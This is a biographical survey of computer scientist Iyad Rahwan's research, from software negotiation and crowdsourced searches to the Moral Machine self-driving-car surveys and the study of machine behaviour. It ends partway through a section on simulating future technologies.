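# Iyad Rahwan: his career and ideas, from Aleppo to the Max Planck Institute in Berlin

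## From Aleppo to Abu Dhabi: negotiating software and searches by crowds

Iyad Rahwan (born in Aleppo, Syria, in 1978) is a Syrian-Australian computer scientist who studies how people and intelligent machines affect each other. He directs the Center for Humans and Machines, which he founded in 2019 at Berlin's Max Planck Institute for Human Development. His best-known project is the Moral Machine, a website opened in 2016 that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. He trained in artificial intelligence and first worked on programs that bargain with one another, then on contests in which thousands of strangers searched for balloons and people.

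| Years | Institution | Post or studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| until about 1999 | United Arab Emirates University, Al Ain | Studied informatics |
| after 1999 | Swinburne University of Technology, Melbourne | Began a doctorate, then transferred |
| until 2004 | University of Melbourne | Wrote his thesis; degree 2005 |
| 2004 or 2005 to 2010 | British University in Dubai | Lecturer, then senior lecturer |
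| 2010 to 2015 | Masdar Institute, Abu Dhabi | Assistant professor, then associate professor |
| 2015 to 2020 | MIT Media Lab | Associate professor; led the Scalable Cooperation group |
| since 2019 | Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin | Director, Center for Humans and Machines |

The records disagree about the date of Rahwan's doctorate and his rank at Masdar. The title page of his thesis, *Interest-based Negotiation in Multi-Agent Systems*, is dated August 2004, but his employers date the degree to 2005. This is probably the usual gap between submitting a thesis and receiving the degree, since in the acknowledgements he thanks a colleague in Dubai for support while he revised the text for his examiners. According to *New Director*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on his appointment, he became an associate professor at Masdar in 2010. The institute's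 short CV, *Iyad Rahwan*, lists him there as assistant professor and then associate professor, without dates. The CV is more likely right, since the press release seems to have combined the two ranks.

### Bargaining over reasons

Rahwan recalls in his thesis that he applied for a doctorate partly to gain the credentials for an Internet business, but lost interest in the business once he had started the research. David Kinny, who taught him a course on software agents, introduced him to Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne, who became his supervisor.

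A software agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation and pursues its own goals in a system of other agents. One agent might shop for a phone connection for its user while others sell capacity for telephone companies. Computer scientists had already studied many ways for such agents to trade, mostly auctions and alternating offers. Most of this work assumed that each agent knows from the start which deals are possible and what each is worth to it. Rahwan thought this was often false. An agent booking a trip from Melbourne to Sydney may wrongly believe that flying costs more than driving, and then bargain for the wrong deal.

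His answer was interest-based negotiation, in which the parties disclose the goals behind their demands so that each can offer other ways of meeting them. The idea comes from advice to human negotiators by Roger Fisher and colleagues, who distinguish a position (what someone demands) from an interest (why they demand it). Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum (2003) applied it to software in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation*. They argued that an agent prefers one deal to another because of some goal, so another agent can change the preference by discussing the goal. The thesis extends this to the further goals and beliefs behind that goal. For example, a customer wants a hire car to get to Sydney for a conference, which he wants to attend because he believes it includes a workshop on his subject. If he can't get the car, there may be another way to Sydney, and if the workshop has been cancelled,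 he may not need to go at all.

In an example with made-up figures, a buyer would pay at most $200 for a hire car that costs the seller $250 to supply, so no price suits both. The seller asks why the buyer needs the car, learns that he wants to reach another city, and offers a train ticket, which costs her $100 and is worth $180 to him.

| | Lowest price the seller can accept | Highest price the buyer will pay | Possible prices |
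| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire car | $250 | $200 | none |
| Train ticket | $100 | $180 | $100 to $180 |

There is now $80 to divide. At a price of $140, each side gains $40. Rahwan's own example in the thesis is similar. The buyer offers $200 for a car and the seller wants $400, so they agree on a $200 flight instead, on which she earns just as much.

Disclosure does not make the division fair, though. The seller has heard the buyer bid $200 for the car and now knows why he wanted it, so she can guess roughly what the journey is worth to him and ask $175, while he knows nothing of her $100 cost. He is still $5 better off than with no deal. But disclosure can leave him worse off when a bargain was possible without it. If the car had cost the seller only $150, the two might have settled on $175 without discussing the journey. A seller who learns that he must be in the other city by morning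 has good reason to hold out for $200.

The thesis also shows that mistaken beliefs can lead an agent to pursue a worse deal. Rahwan defines the utility of a deal to an agent as the worth of the state it leads to, minus the cost of the agent's own part in it. He then distinguishes the utility the agent perceives from the utility it actually gets. In one example, a car buyer values safety at 18 and cheap spare parts at 12, and either of two cars costs him 10. He believes that the first car is safe (18 − 10 = 8) and that the second's only advantage is cheap parts (12 − 10 = 2), so he bargains for the first. But the second car is also safe and would bring him 18 + 12 − 10 = 20. He can't discover this by haggling, because haggling doesn't change his beliefs. A seller who tells him the truth about the second car improves the deal. But the seller may be mistaken or lying, and Rahwan also proved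 that agents can end up worse off after arguing than if they had only bargained.

In *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (2011), Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, including Rahwan and Sonenberg, found in simulations that agents did better when they exchanged information about their interests than when they only made concessions. Simulated agents disclose their interests when programmed to, but people can refuse or exploit what others disclose.

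In *The Effects of Goal Revelation on Computer-Mediated Negotiation* (2009), Gal, D'souza, Rahwan and colleagues tested this on 22 people in the Boston area. Pairs played a game on a five-by-five board of coloured squares. Each player had a piece to move, seven coloured chips, and a goal square that the other could not see. Entering a square used up a chip of its colour. Reaching the goal earned 100 points and each leftover chip 10, and players were paid according to their points. At least one player in each pair could not reach the goal without trading chips, and the pair had four minutes to trade. Twelve people could respond to an offer by asking what the other player's goal was. The other ten could only make, accept and reject offers.

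Over the same 65 games, pairs who could ask about goals reached 47 agreements, and pairs who could only make offers reached 38. In the 30 games where someone disclosed a goal, the two players together gained 49 points from trading, against 32 in the same games under the offers-only rules. The benefit went to the players who disclosed, who gained 41 points against 23, while those who asked gained 8 against 9. So the askers did not exploit what they learned. Most of them could reach their own goal without help, and they used the answer to work out which chips the other player needed. In a larger set of 112 games, players disclosed their goals 76% of the times they were asked.

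This evidence is encouraging but weak. The differences in points have reported p-values of about 0.04, but their t statistics (1.6 and 1.7) would miss the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. Earlier experiments had also found people more cooperative in this game than in abstract tables of payoffs, so the results may slightly overstate how cooperative people are. Dsouza, Gal and colleagues again found, in *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation* (2013), that most people disclose their goals when asked and that this leads to better agreements.

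### Dubai, and debates that reward honesty

By the time of the Boston experiment, Rahwan had spent several years at the British University in Dubai. He continued the Melbourne work through an Australian Research Council grant with Sonenberg and Frank Dignum of Utrecht University. His other projects, with his students, included a self-organising taxi dispatch system and a standard format for recording arguments on the Web. He also continued to publish regularly with Nick Jennings of the University of Southampton, who had hosted him for two months during his doctorate and co-written an early survey of negotiation by argument with him.

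Rahwan's most theoretical work of these years was with Kate Larson, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Programs that argue for their owners will argue strategically, and may withhold whatever hurts their case. Rahwan and Larson therefore turned to mechanism design, the part of game theory that deals with designing a game's rules so that self-interested players behave in some desirable way, such as telling the truth. They applied this method, which economists had long used for auctions, to debates and called the result argumentation mechanism design.

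In Rahwan and Larson's model, each player puts forward arguments, some arguments defeat others, and a rule decides which ones stand. They began with a rule called grounded semantics. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments defeat, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose, for example, that a witness wants claim A to stand but also knows fact B, which defeats A. Under this rule, she does best to keep B to herself. Rahwan and Larson looked for conditions under which every player's best strategy is to reveal all of their arguments.

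They first found such conditions for rather odd players, who want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible and who can hide arguments but cannot make them up. Their 2009 paper with Fernando Tohmé, *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, deals with players who care about one particular argument, which is closer to how a lawyer or a salesman behaves, and contains the first analysis of players who can lie. These theorems about idealised debates give conditions under which honesty is safe, and the example of the witness with fact B shows how easily those conditions fail.

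### From reasons to peer pressure

In 2010 Rahwan moved to the Masdar Institute, a research university in Abu Dhabi set up in cooperation with MIT, and he was also a visiting scholar at MIT. His *Research Statement* (2010), dated 2 November, shows his views changing. Most of the plans in it still concern argument: a game theory of debate, and programs that can argue with people who reason imperfectly. But in the last item he wrote that he had recently realised that "much of our opinion and behavior is driven by subtle social processes", such as influence and peer pressure, which he contrasted with "rational deliberative reasoning". This was a significant admission from someone who had spent about ten years on programs that change one another's minds by giving reasons.

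By then he was working with Alex Pentland's research group at the MIT Media Lab. Pentland's field was computational social science, the study of human behaviour with large data sets, online experiments and computer models. Rahwan and the group were looking for incentives that would change how whole groups behave. Their preliminary theoretical analysis showed that, under certain conditions, pressure from people one knows can reduce free-riding on a shared good. Experiments to test this were under way. As evidence that social incentives could move people on a large scale, Rahwan cited a contest that a team from MIT had won the year before.

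### Ten balloons

On 5 December 2009 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten positions. An intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. The MIT team finished in 8 hours and 52 minutes through social mobilization, which means recruiting many people quickly through their personal contacts to carry out one task.

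The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received half of it, the person who had recruited the finder received half as much again, and so on back up the chain. If Alice recruits Bob, Bob recruits Carol, Carol recruits Dave, and Dave spots a balloon, the payments are these:

| Person | Part in the chain | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dave | found the balloon | $2,000 |
| Carol | recruited Dave | $1,000 |
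| Bob | recruited Carol | $500 |
| Alice | recruited Bob | $250 |
| | Total | $3,750 |

The total stays below $4,000 however long the chain is, because each payment is half of what is left. For a chain of r people and a budget v, the payments add up to v(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^r), which equals v(1 − 1/2^r).

An ordinary referral bonus gives people a reason to tell anyone who might do the job. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) explains that these recursive payments also give them a reason to tell someone who will never see a balloon but might pass the word on. The finder's share is the same however long the chain is, so nobody gains by ignoring a friend's link and signing up directly.

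If somebody is bound to find the balloons sooner or later, every new recruit is also a rival. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) examines whether searchers should still recruit. In its smallest example there are three searchers, two of whom can each bring in one friend. If neither does, each expects a third of a finder's reward. If both do, each expects only three-tenths. Yet each does better by recruiting, whatever the other does, so both recruit. The general result, which helps whoever wants the balloons found, is that when everyone else is recruiting all their friends, you should too, provided that no single person's recruits and their recruits make up more than half of the searchers.

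People can also cheat the scheme by using false names. A finder who signs up under one name and then recruits himself under another collects $3,000 instead of $2,000, and with enough false names he can take nearly the whole $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this in their data and suspected that the contest had ended before people noticed the trick.

Almost 4,400 people joined in the 36 hours or so before the balloons went up. They formed 845 separate recruitment trees, the largest with 602 people and the deepest with 14 levels. On average each person recruited 0.80 others, so about four in five joined through someone else's link. In an earlier newsletter campaign that rewarded recommendations, the average was 0.26. It is hard to know how much the payments contributed, since the balloon hunt also had a deadline, a lot of publicity and the appeal of a strange game.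 In *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt* (2013), Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, including Rahwan, wrote only that the scheme "may have played an important role".

Rahwan's documented role was in the analysis afterwards. He is second among the seven authors listed on the 2010 paper, a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2011. The paper does not list the team's members, and in his research statement he cites the winning strategy without saying he was on the winning team. Manuel Cebrian, then at MIT, was also an author, and he and Rahwan kept publishing together for the next decade.

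### Five suspects and a shredder

In 2012 Rahwan led a winning team, according to his MIT Media Lab biography, *Iyad Rahwan*. In the US State Department's Tag Challenge, held on 31 March, five actors playing thieves walked set routes through Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington. The organisers released a mug shot of each at eight in the morning local time, and the actors stayed in view for 12 hours. Rahwan's team included people from Masdar, Jennings and his colleagues at Southampton, and Cebrian, who had since moved to the University of California, San Diego. No one on the team was in any of the five cities. They used recursive payments like those of 2009 and won by finding three of the five suspects.

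The balloons could have been anywhere, but this time searchers knew the target cities, so they could choose whom to tell. Rutherford and colleagues examined whether people in a hurry target their messages or broadcast to everyone. They collected tweets about the contest, left out those from the competing teams, and counted how many addressed a particular user by name. That share rose to about 70% as the day approached, and about 65% of the users addressed were in one of the target cities. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 46% of messages aimed at a target city.

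London and New York attract many messages anyway because they are big. To allow for this, Rutherford and colleagues simulated messages moving between cities at random, using the number of flights as a proxy for the strength of social ties. Only 5% ended up in the five cities. To get close to the real figure of 46%, they had to direct the simulated messages towards a target about 30% of the time. That estimate depends heavily on modelling, and nobody traced which tweets led to a sighting. Still, the gap between 5% and 46% is too wide to be explained by the size of London and New York.

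Two of the five suspects got away, and winning teams are a poor sample for judging a method. In *Limits of Social Mobilization* (2013), Rutherford, Cebrian, Rahwan and others simulated the balloon hunt many times. They concluded that it could succeed without help from the mass media but was at the limit of what such a search can do, with a serious risk of failure even in favourable conditions. Success also depended on what they called passive recruits, people who hear of the hunt and report a sighting without ever signing up. False reports are another difficulty, since the 2009 payments reward correct sightings but the team still has to work out which sightings are correct. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* addresses that problem, again using the balloon hunt as its example.

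The worst trouble came from people who wanted the effort to fail. In late 2011 DARPA ran the Shredder Challenge, a contest to reassemble shredded documents. Cebrian's team in San Diego put the puzzle online for volunteers to solve, and saboteurs joined in and undid their work. Rahwan and Cebrian later analysed the episode with Nicolas Stefanovitch and Aamena Alshamsi in *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* (2014). One person can undo in minutes what a crowd took hours to assemble. The 2010 analysis had identified a different risk, that recruits would cheat to get a larger share of the prize. A team can try to deter such cheating by redesigning its payments, but this won't keep out saboteurs, because they don't want the prize.

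## MIT, 2015 to 2020: what people want from self-driving cars

In 2015 Rahwan moved from Abu Dhabi to the MIT Media Lab as an associate professor of media arts and sciences. His Media Lab biography also lists him as AT&T Career Development Professor. He led the Scalable Cooperation research group, which is no longer active. The name refers to cooperation among more people than could know one another. The group's recruitment page, *Scalable Cooperation*, describes tribes, clubs and democracies as inventions that let people cooperate in larger numbers. The group wanted to learn how technology was changing such cooperation and to design new ways of extending it.

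The crowdsourced searches for balloons and suspects had used such a design. Self-driving cars raised a different problem, because each person may be safest if everyone else's car puts the common good first.

### The car people want others to buy

Rahwan worked on this problem with two psychologists, Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics and Azim Shariff, then at the University of Oregon. Their 2015 paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016, reported six online surveys. The researchers paid US residents 25 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The samples add up to 1,928 people.

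| Survey | People | Subject | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76% thought this more moral than killing the ten |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one person; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, with a relative or another person aboard | Median likelihood with a relative aboard: 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
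| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among algorithms | The one that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Requiring the sacrifice by law | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without such regulation | Median likelihood: 21 with it, 59 without |

Most people approve of a car that minimises deaths and are happy for others to have one, but they would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everybody makes it.

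Suppose, for illustration, that a million people each own a self-driving car and also go about on foot. Ten times a year, one of the cars has to kill either its only passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, 100 pedestrians die each year. If every car minimises deaths, ten passengers die, so each person's yearly risk falls from 100 in a million to 10 in a million. But whatever the others do, an owner can lower her own risk by 10 in a million by switching to a car that protects its passenger. Everyone therefore has a reason to switch, and the risk goes back up to 100 in a million. The balloon hunters were in a similar position when they recruited rivals.

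The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a law that binds everyone, but the respondents disliked this too. They were more willing to require the sacrifice of algorithms than of human drivers, but their average agreement with such a requirement was only about 40 out of 100, even when the algorithm would save ten lives. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a legal requirement might cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would put off buying a safer kind of car.

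The arithmetic behind this is sound if crashes of this kind are rare. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, that might save 900 lives a year. If the requirement saved nine more a year, delaying adoption by one year would lose as many lives as the requirement would save in a century.

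It is much less certain that the law would cause such a delay. The survey respondents weren't actually buying cars, and unlike most car buyers, they had just read about a crash in which their own car would kill them. A drop from 59 to 21 on a scale of likelihood can't be converted into years of delay. Bonnefon and colleagues wrote that the gap reflected opinion at the very start of a new public issue and might not last. A government worried about delay could also wait to impose the requirement until most people were already using the cars.

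*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) raises another doubt. People who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises deaths, and most cars carry only one person. This weakens the third survey more than the sixth, in which even people who imagined only themselves at risk were, on average, against regulation. The surveys are good evidence of a conflict between what people approve of and what they would choose for themselves, but they can't establish the claim about lost lives, which remains a possibility.

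### The Moral Machine

These surveys varied little beyond the number of people at risk and who was in the car, and they covered only the United States. Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff also wanted to know whether people cared about age, sex or jaywalking, and whether the answers differed between countries. Combining so many factors produces millions of possible dilemmas, too many for an ordinary survey, so the three planned a website that people would visit for fun. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of the Media Lab built it, and it opened in June 2016 as the Moral Machine.

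A visitor to the site sees two pictures of a self-driving car that is about to crash. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows a summary that compares the visitor's choices with the average of everyone else's. Visitors can share this summary with their friends.

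Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The accepted manuscript by Awad and colleagues puts the number of people at over 2.3 million. The site varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- legal crossing or jaywalking
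- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

Each session had 13 dilemmas, two focused on each of the first six factors and one entirely random. The site set the last three factors at random in every dilemma.

To measure a factor, Awad and colleagues took the probability that visitors spared characters with one attribute and subtracted the probability that they spared characters with the opposite attribute, averaging over everything else in the scene. For age, the difference was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the young about three times in four, not that 49% of people preferred to save the young. When a young group faces an old one, the visitor spares exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be 0.745 and 0.255.

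The site's random assignment makes this a fair comparison. Jaywalking, for example, was about equally common among old and young characters. If the old characters had jaywalked more often, an apparent preference for youth might have been a preference for people who obey the law.

The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared the criminal less often than the dog. Respondents' own sex, age, income, education, politics and religion made little difference, and none of these reversed a preference. Men, for instance, favoured saving women, though less strongly than women did.

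Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three groups:

- A Western group took in North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern group included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It had a much weaker preference for the young.
- A Southern group consisted of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. It cared more than the others about sparing the young, women and the fit, and less about putting humans before pets.

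The differences also correlated with features of the countries. For example, respondents in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly.

### Equal treatment, volunteers and popular opinion

The Moral Machine's dilemmas gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this had made people appear prejudiced. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should treat different groups. Some had to choose between killing men and killing women, and 87.7% chose to save the women. Others could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% of them did. For age, about 80% of those given this option chose equal treatment.

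In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second survey, whose third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose equal treatment for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equal treatment had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

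They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after the dilemmas, had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count. Visitors could put a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. This was the most common answer for sex and fitness, but not for age, where visitors still leaned clearly towards saving the young. Social status was the only factor on which the sliders contradicted the dilemmas. Visitors had favoured high-status characters when forced to choose, but asked for equal treatment when the sliders let them.

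Both sides' data suggest that many people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. The results differ on age, and neither method resolves the difference. The sliders started from positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have biased the answers towards those choices. Bigman and Gray's third survey found that 89.9% preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that used them, but it grouped age with sex and status. Someone who wanted to protect children but opposed favouring the rich could not express both views.

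Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it when answering, and that the effect of age would have disappeared if millions had done so. This is true, but a person may think a car should have no policy on age and still save the child when made to choose on the website.

The visitors had also chosen to take part. Awad and colleagues accepted that their sample might not match any country's population and warned policymakers against treating the results as the final word. In their defence, they noted that the country groups resembled those in earlier cultural research. The best evidence on this point comes from their critics Bigman and Gray, whose samples roughly matched the American and British populations. When these people faced forced choices, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. That is reassuring about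 the United States and Britain, but it doesn't help with a country where the website had only a little over 100 visitors.

Even a perfect opinion survey would not show how a car should behave. Bigman and Gray imagined a version of the site that made visitors choose between black and white people. It might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should be racist. Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences need not be the main basis of policy, and in their reply they treated the preference for high status as a bias that respondents would probably not want cars to act on. They argued for collecting opinions because people who find a car's rules repugnant may refuse to ride in it or share the road with it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, for example, had ruled out distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues thought a government could reasonably follow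 the commission, but should be ready for public anger when a car killed a child.

This is a good reason to study public opinion, but the 2018 paper sometimes goes further. It ends with the hope that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has decided what is right. That would require a way to separate the preferences worth following from the biases, which averaging millions of clicks cannot provide. Rahwan's broader proposal, society-in-the-loop, gives the public an ongoing role in setting and checking an algorithm's values.

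The scenarios also assume that the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die. Real cars mostly distribute risks among people, and someone who would sacrifice one person to save two when the outcome is certain might decide differently about a small chance of injury.

Researchers still use the design, now often to test language models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) gave the dilemmas to 52 models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size brought their answers about 21% closer to the human averages. Those averages come from forced choices, so a closer match is not necessarily a moral improvement. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) responds to Bigman and Gray's criticism by adding an option to treat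 all lives equally. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses 137 countries from the original data as voters to test methods for collective choice.

### Cooperative programs, small cities and frightening faces

The group also studied cooperation between people and programs. Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff worked with Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, on *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018). The team looked for an algorithm that could cooperate with a stranger whose interests partly conflicted with its own. They used repeated two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

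They compared 25 existing algorithms, and only S++ performed near the top on every measure. It switches among strategies according to their payoffs. It soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with one another either.

Crandall and colleagues then gave the program a way to talk. The new version, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), works in a cycle:

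1. It keeps the strategies that could earn at least the average payoff it currently treats as achievable.
2. Among these, it looks for strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.
3. It picks one, sends messages from a fixed list to announce its plans, and follows the strategy for several rounds.
4. It adjusts its target payoff to what it has actually earned, and starts again.

In the last of three experiments, 66 people played three games against S# or one another. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, even though players could promise to cooperate and then cheat. In Rahwan's thesis, programs had used reasons to try to persuade one another, but S# only had to announce what it planned to do and respond to its partner's proposals. Players weren't told whether their partner was S# or a person, and many couldn't tell,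 so the experiment doesn't show how well people would cooperate with a partner they knew was a machine.

Rahwan and Morgan Frank, also at the Media Lab, studied how automation could affect jobs. Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared 380 US urban areas in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*. They multiplied existing estimates of the probability that computers could do each occupation by the occupation's share of local employment, then added up the results. If half of a city's workers have jobs with a probability of 0.9 and half have jobs with a probability of 0.3, the city scores 0.60. The 50 largest cities together also scored 0.60, while the 50 smallest scored 0.65. Small cities had more cashiers, whose work seemed easy to automate, and large ones had more managers and technical specialists.

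The score does not predict unemployment, since it leaves out new jobs and counts jobs that change without disappearing. The underlying estimates are also disputed. One study put 47% of US employment at high risk, while a more cautious one put the figure at 9%. Frank and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern with the cautious estimates. The pattern also depends partly on the assumption that software developers are hard to replace, which looks less plausible now.

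For Halloween 2016 the group made the Nightmare Machine, a website of computer-generated horror pictures. One neural network learned to generate faces from 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and a second algorithm gave the faces the look of a frightening picture (Yanardag, Obradovich and colleagues, *Nightmare Machine*, 2021). More than 300,000 visitors cast 1,091,345 votes on whether 500 of these images were scary.

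That October, Rahwan told MIT News that the early votes were clear: "the AI demon is here, and it can terrify us." But in the full results, "scary" got only slightly more votes than "not scary". A separate experiment with 752 people supports his claim better, because the generated faces increased anxiety and negative feelings more than control images did. The researchers had chosen the frightening picture themselves, however, so what would scare people was not determined by the machine alone.

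## Berlin since 2019: studying how machines behave

In April 2019 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced that Rahwan would head its new Center for Humans and Machines. He moved to Berlin that summer but remained an associate professor at MIT until June 2020.

As a Max Planck director, Rahwan runs one research centre and is one of several directors of the institute. The chart in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Spotlight 2026* (2026) lists five centres, each with its own director, including one due to open that autumn. Heading the whole institute is a separate post, that of managing director. Ulman Lindenberger, a psychologist who studies development across the lifespan, held it when Rahwan was appointed, and Rahwan has held it too.

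In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *The challenges posed by the information revolution* (2023), Rahwan said he moved because the Max Planck Society trusts its researchers and lets them work on big questions for a long time, and because he likes living in a large, cosmopolitan city. He described the centre as organised "a bit like a startup incubator". A start-up can't know how the market will respond, so it has to try different ideas. He thinks this takes an egalitarian atmosphere and the authority to drop things fast. The staff come from fields as far apart as physics and political science, and they also work with artists and film-makers. Rahwan paints and draws cartoons about people and machines.

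### Watching what algorithms do

The centre's founding idea dates from October 2017, when Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian sat in Harvard Yard trying to name the kind of research they did. Rahwan thought of his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, and wondered why only computer scientists were studying algorithms. He recalled the conversation in an August 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*.

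The result was *Machine behaviour* (2019), a review article in *Nature* with 23 authors. Rahwan, Cebrian and Nick Obradovich, also of the Media Lab, contributed equally. The other twenty included Couzin and several of Rahwan's earlier collaborators, among them Jennings, Pentland, Crandall, Bonnefon and Shariff. Cebrian and Obradovich later also worked at the Berlin centre.

Machine behaviour is the study of AI systems by observing what they do among people and other machines, as biologists study animals. Engineers usually test whether a system does its job, such as recognising faces accurately. A behavioural scientist would ask what else it does once people are using it. Reading the code often can't answer that, because companies keep most of it secret and the outcome also depends on the data and on how people react. Rahwan gives the example of a very simple program that only repeats other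 people's posts, but whose effects are still hard to foresee.

The authors borrowed their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a biologist who asked four different questions about any animal behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a news-ranking algorithm shows its readers more and more angry posts:

| Tinbergen's question | What it asks | A possible answer for the news feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
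| Mechanism | What produces the behaviour now? | The algorithm puts posts that it expects to attract comments first, and angry posts attract many |
| Development | How did this system acquire it? | It learned from readers' past clicks and comments, and goes on learning from new ones |
| Function | Why does the behaviour persist and spread? | Comments keep readers on the site, which brings in advertising money, so the company keeps the algorithm and rivals copy it |
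| Evolution | Which earlier designs shaped it? | Engineers adapted it from a program for recommending products, which already treated a click as a sign of approval |

All four answers can be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. An engineer could change the ranking rule fairly easily, but the answer about function explains why the company might not want to. Rahwan and colleagues pointed out that a site that does not maximise engagement may do worse than its competitors or go out of business. Companies therefore face much the same social dilemma as owners of self-driving cars, which suggests a rule that binds every company.

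Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that a mature science of machine behaviour might have warned Facebook's designers early about polarisation and misinformation. That claim is speculative, since the field barely existed, and his example of a carmaker makes a better case. In it, self-driving cars have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, but one company's cars kill far fewer passengers than the others and twice as many pedestrians. If, over the same distance, a typical company's cars killed six passengers and two pedestrians, while this company's killed two passengers and four pedestrians, a test that only counted deaths would rank this company's cars as safer, with six deaths against eight.

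An economist could find this pattern in accident records without knowing how the cars work, but the records alone wouldn't explain it. The company might have programmed its cars to protect their passengers, or it might sell most of them in crowded cities. To tell which, researchers would have to compare cars on similar streets, and would probably need the engineers' help.

Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, objects to this way of talking about machines. According to Rahwan, she thinks that giving machines agency takes responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving. Rahwan replied that "behaviour" does not imply free will, since biologists also study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms. The *Nature* article similarly argues that an owner is responsible if their dog bites a passer-by, but that it is still useful to study how dogs behave.

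This is a good answer to the charge of confusing machines with people, but a weaker one to Bryson's practical worry about who gets the blame. Rahwan's own language invites that worry, since he said in the same interview that machines increasingly "have agency". A dog usually has one owner, but when a news feed spreads a lie, the person who wrote it, the engineers and the company all played some part, and the comparison doesn't help to divide the blame among them. Still, studying behaviour need not excuse anybody. Accident records like those in the carmaker example could be strong evidence against the carmaker.

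### Experiments on technology that does not exist yet

Researchers can observe machines in use only after the machines have been deployed, when it may be hard to change them. Before then, changing them would be easy, but nobody knows what they will do. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) hope to escape this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, with experiments that simulate a technology that does not yet exist and measure how people respond to it. They call this approach science fiction science. Researchers assign present-day participants to different versions of a possible future and compare how the groups behave.

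The simplest simulation is a written description. Others use pictures, as the Moral Machine did, or virtual reality. In one experiment, people took orders from a robot boss while experimenters watching through cameras made its decisions. Mock Mars missions in purpose-built habitats are among the most expensive simulations.

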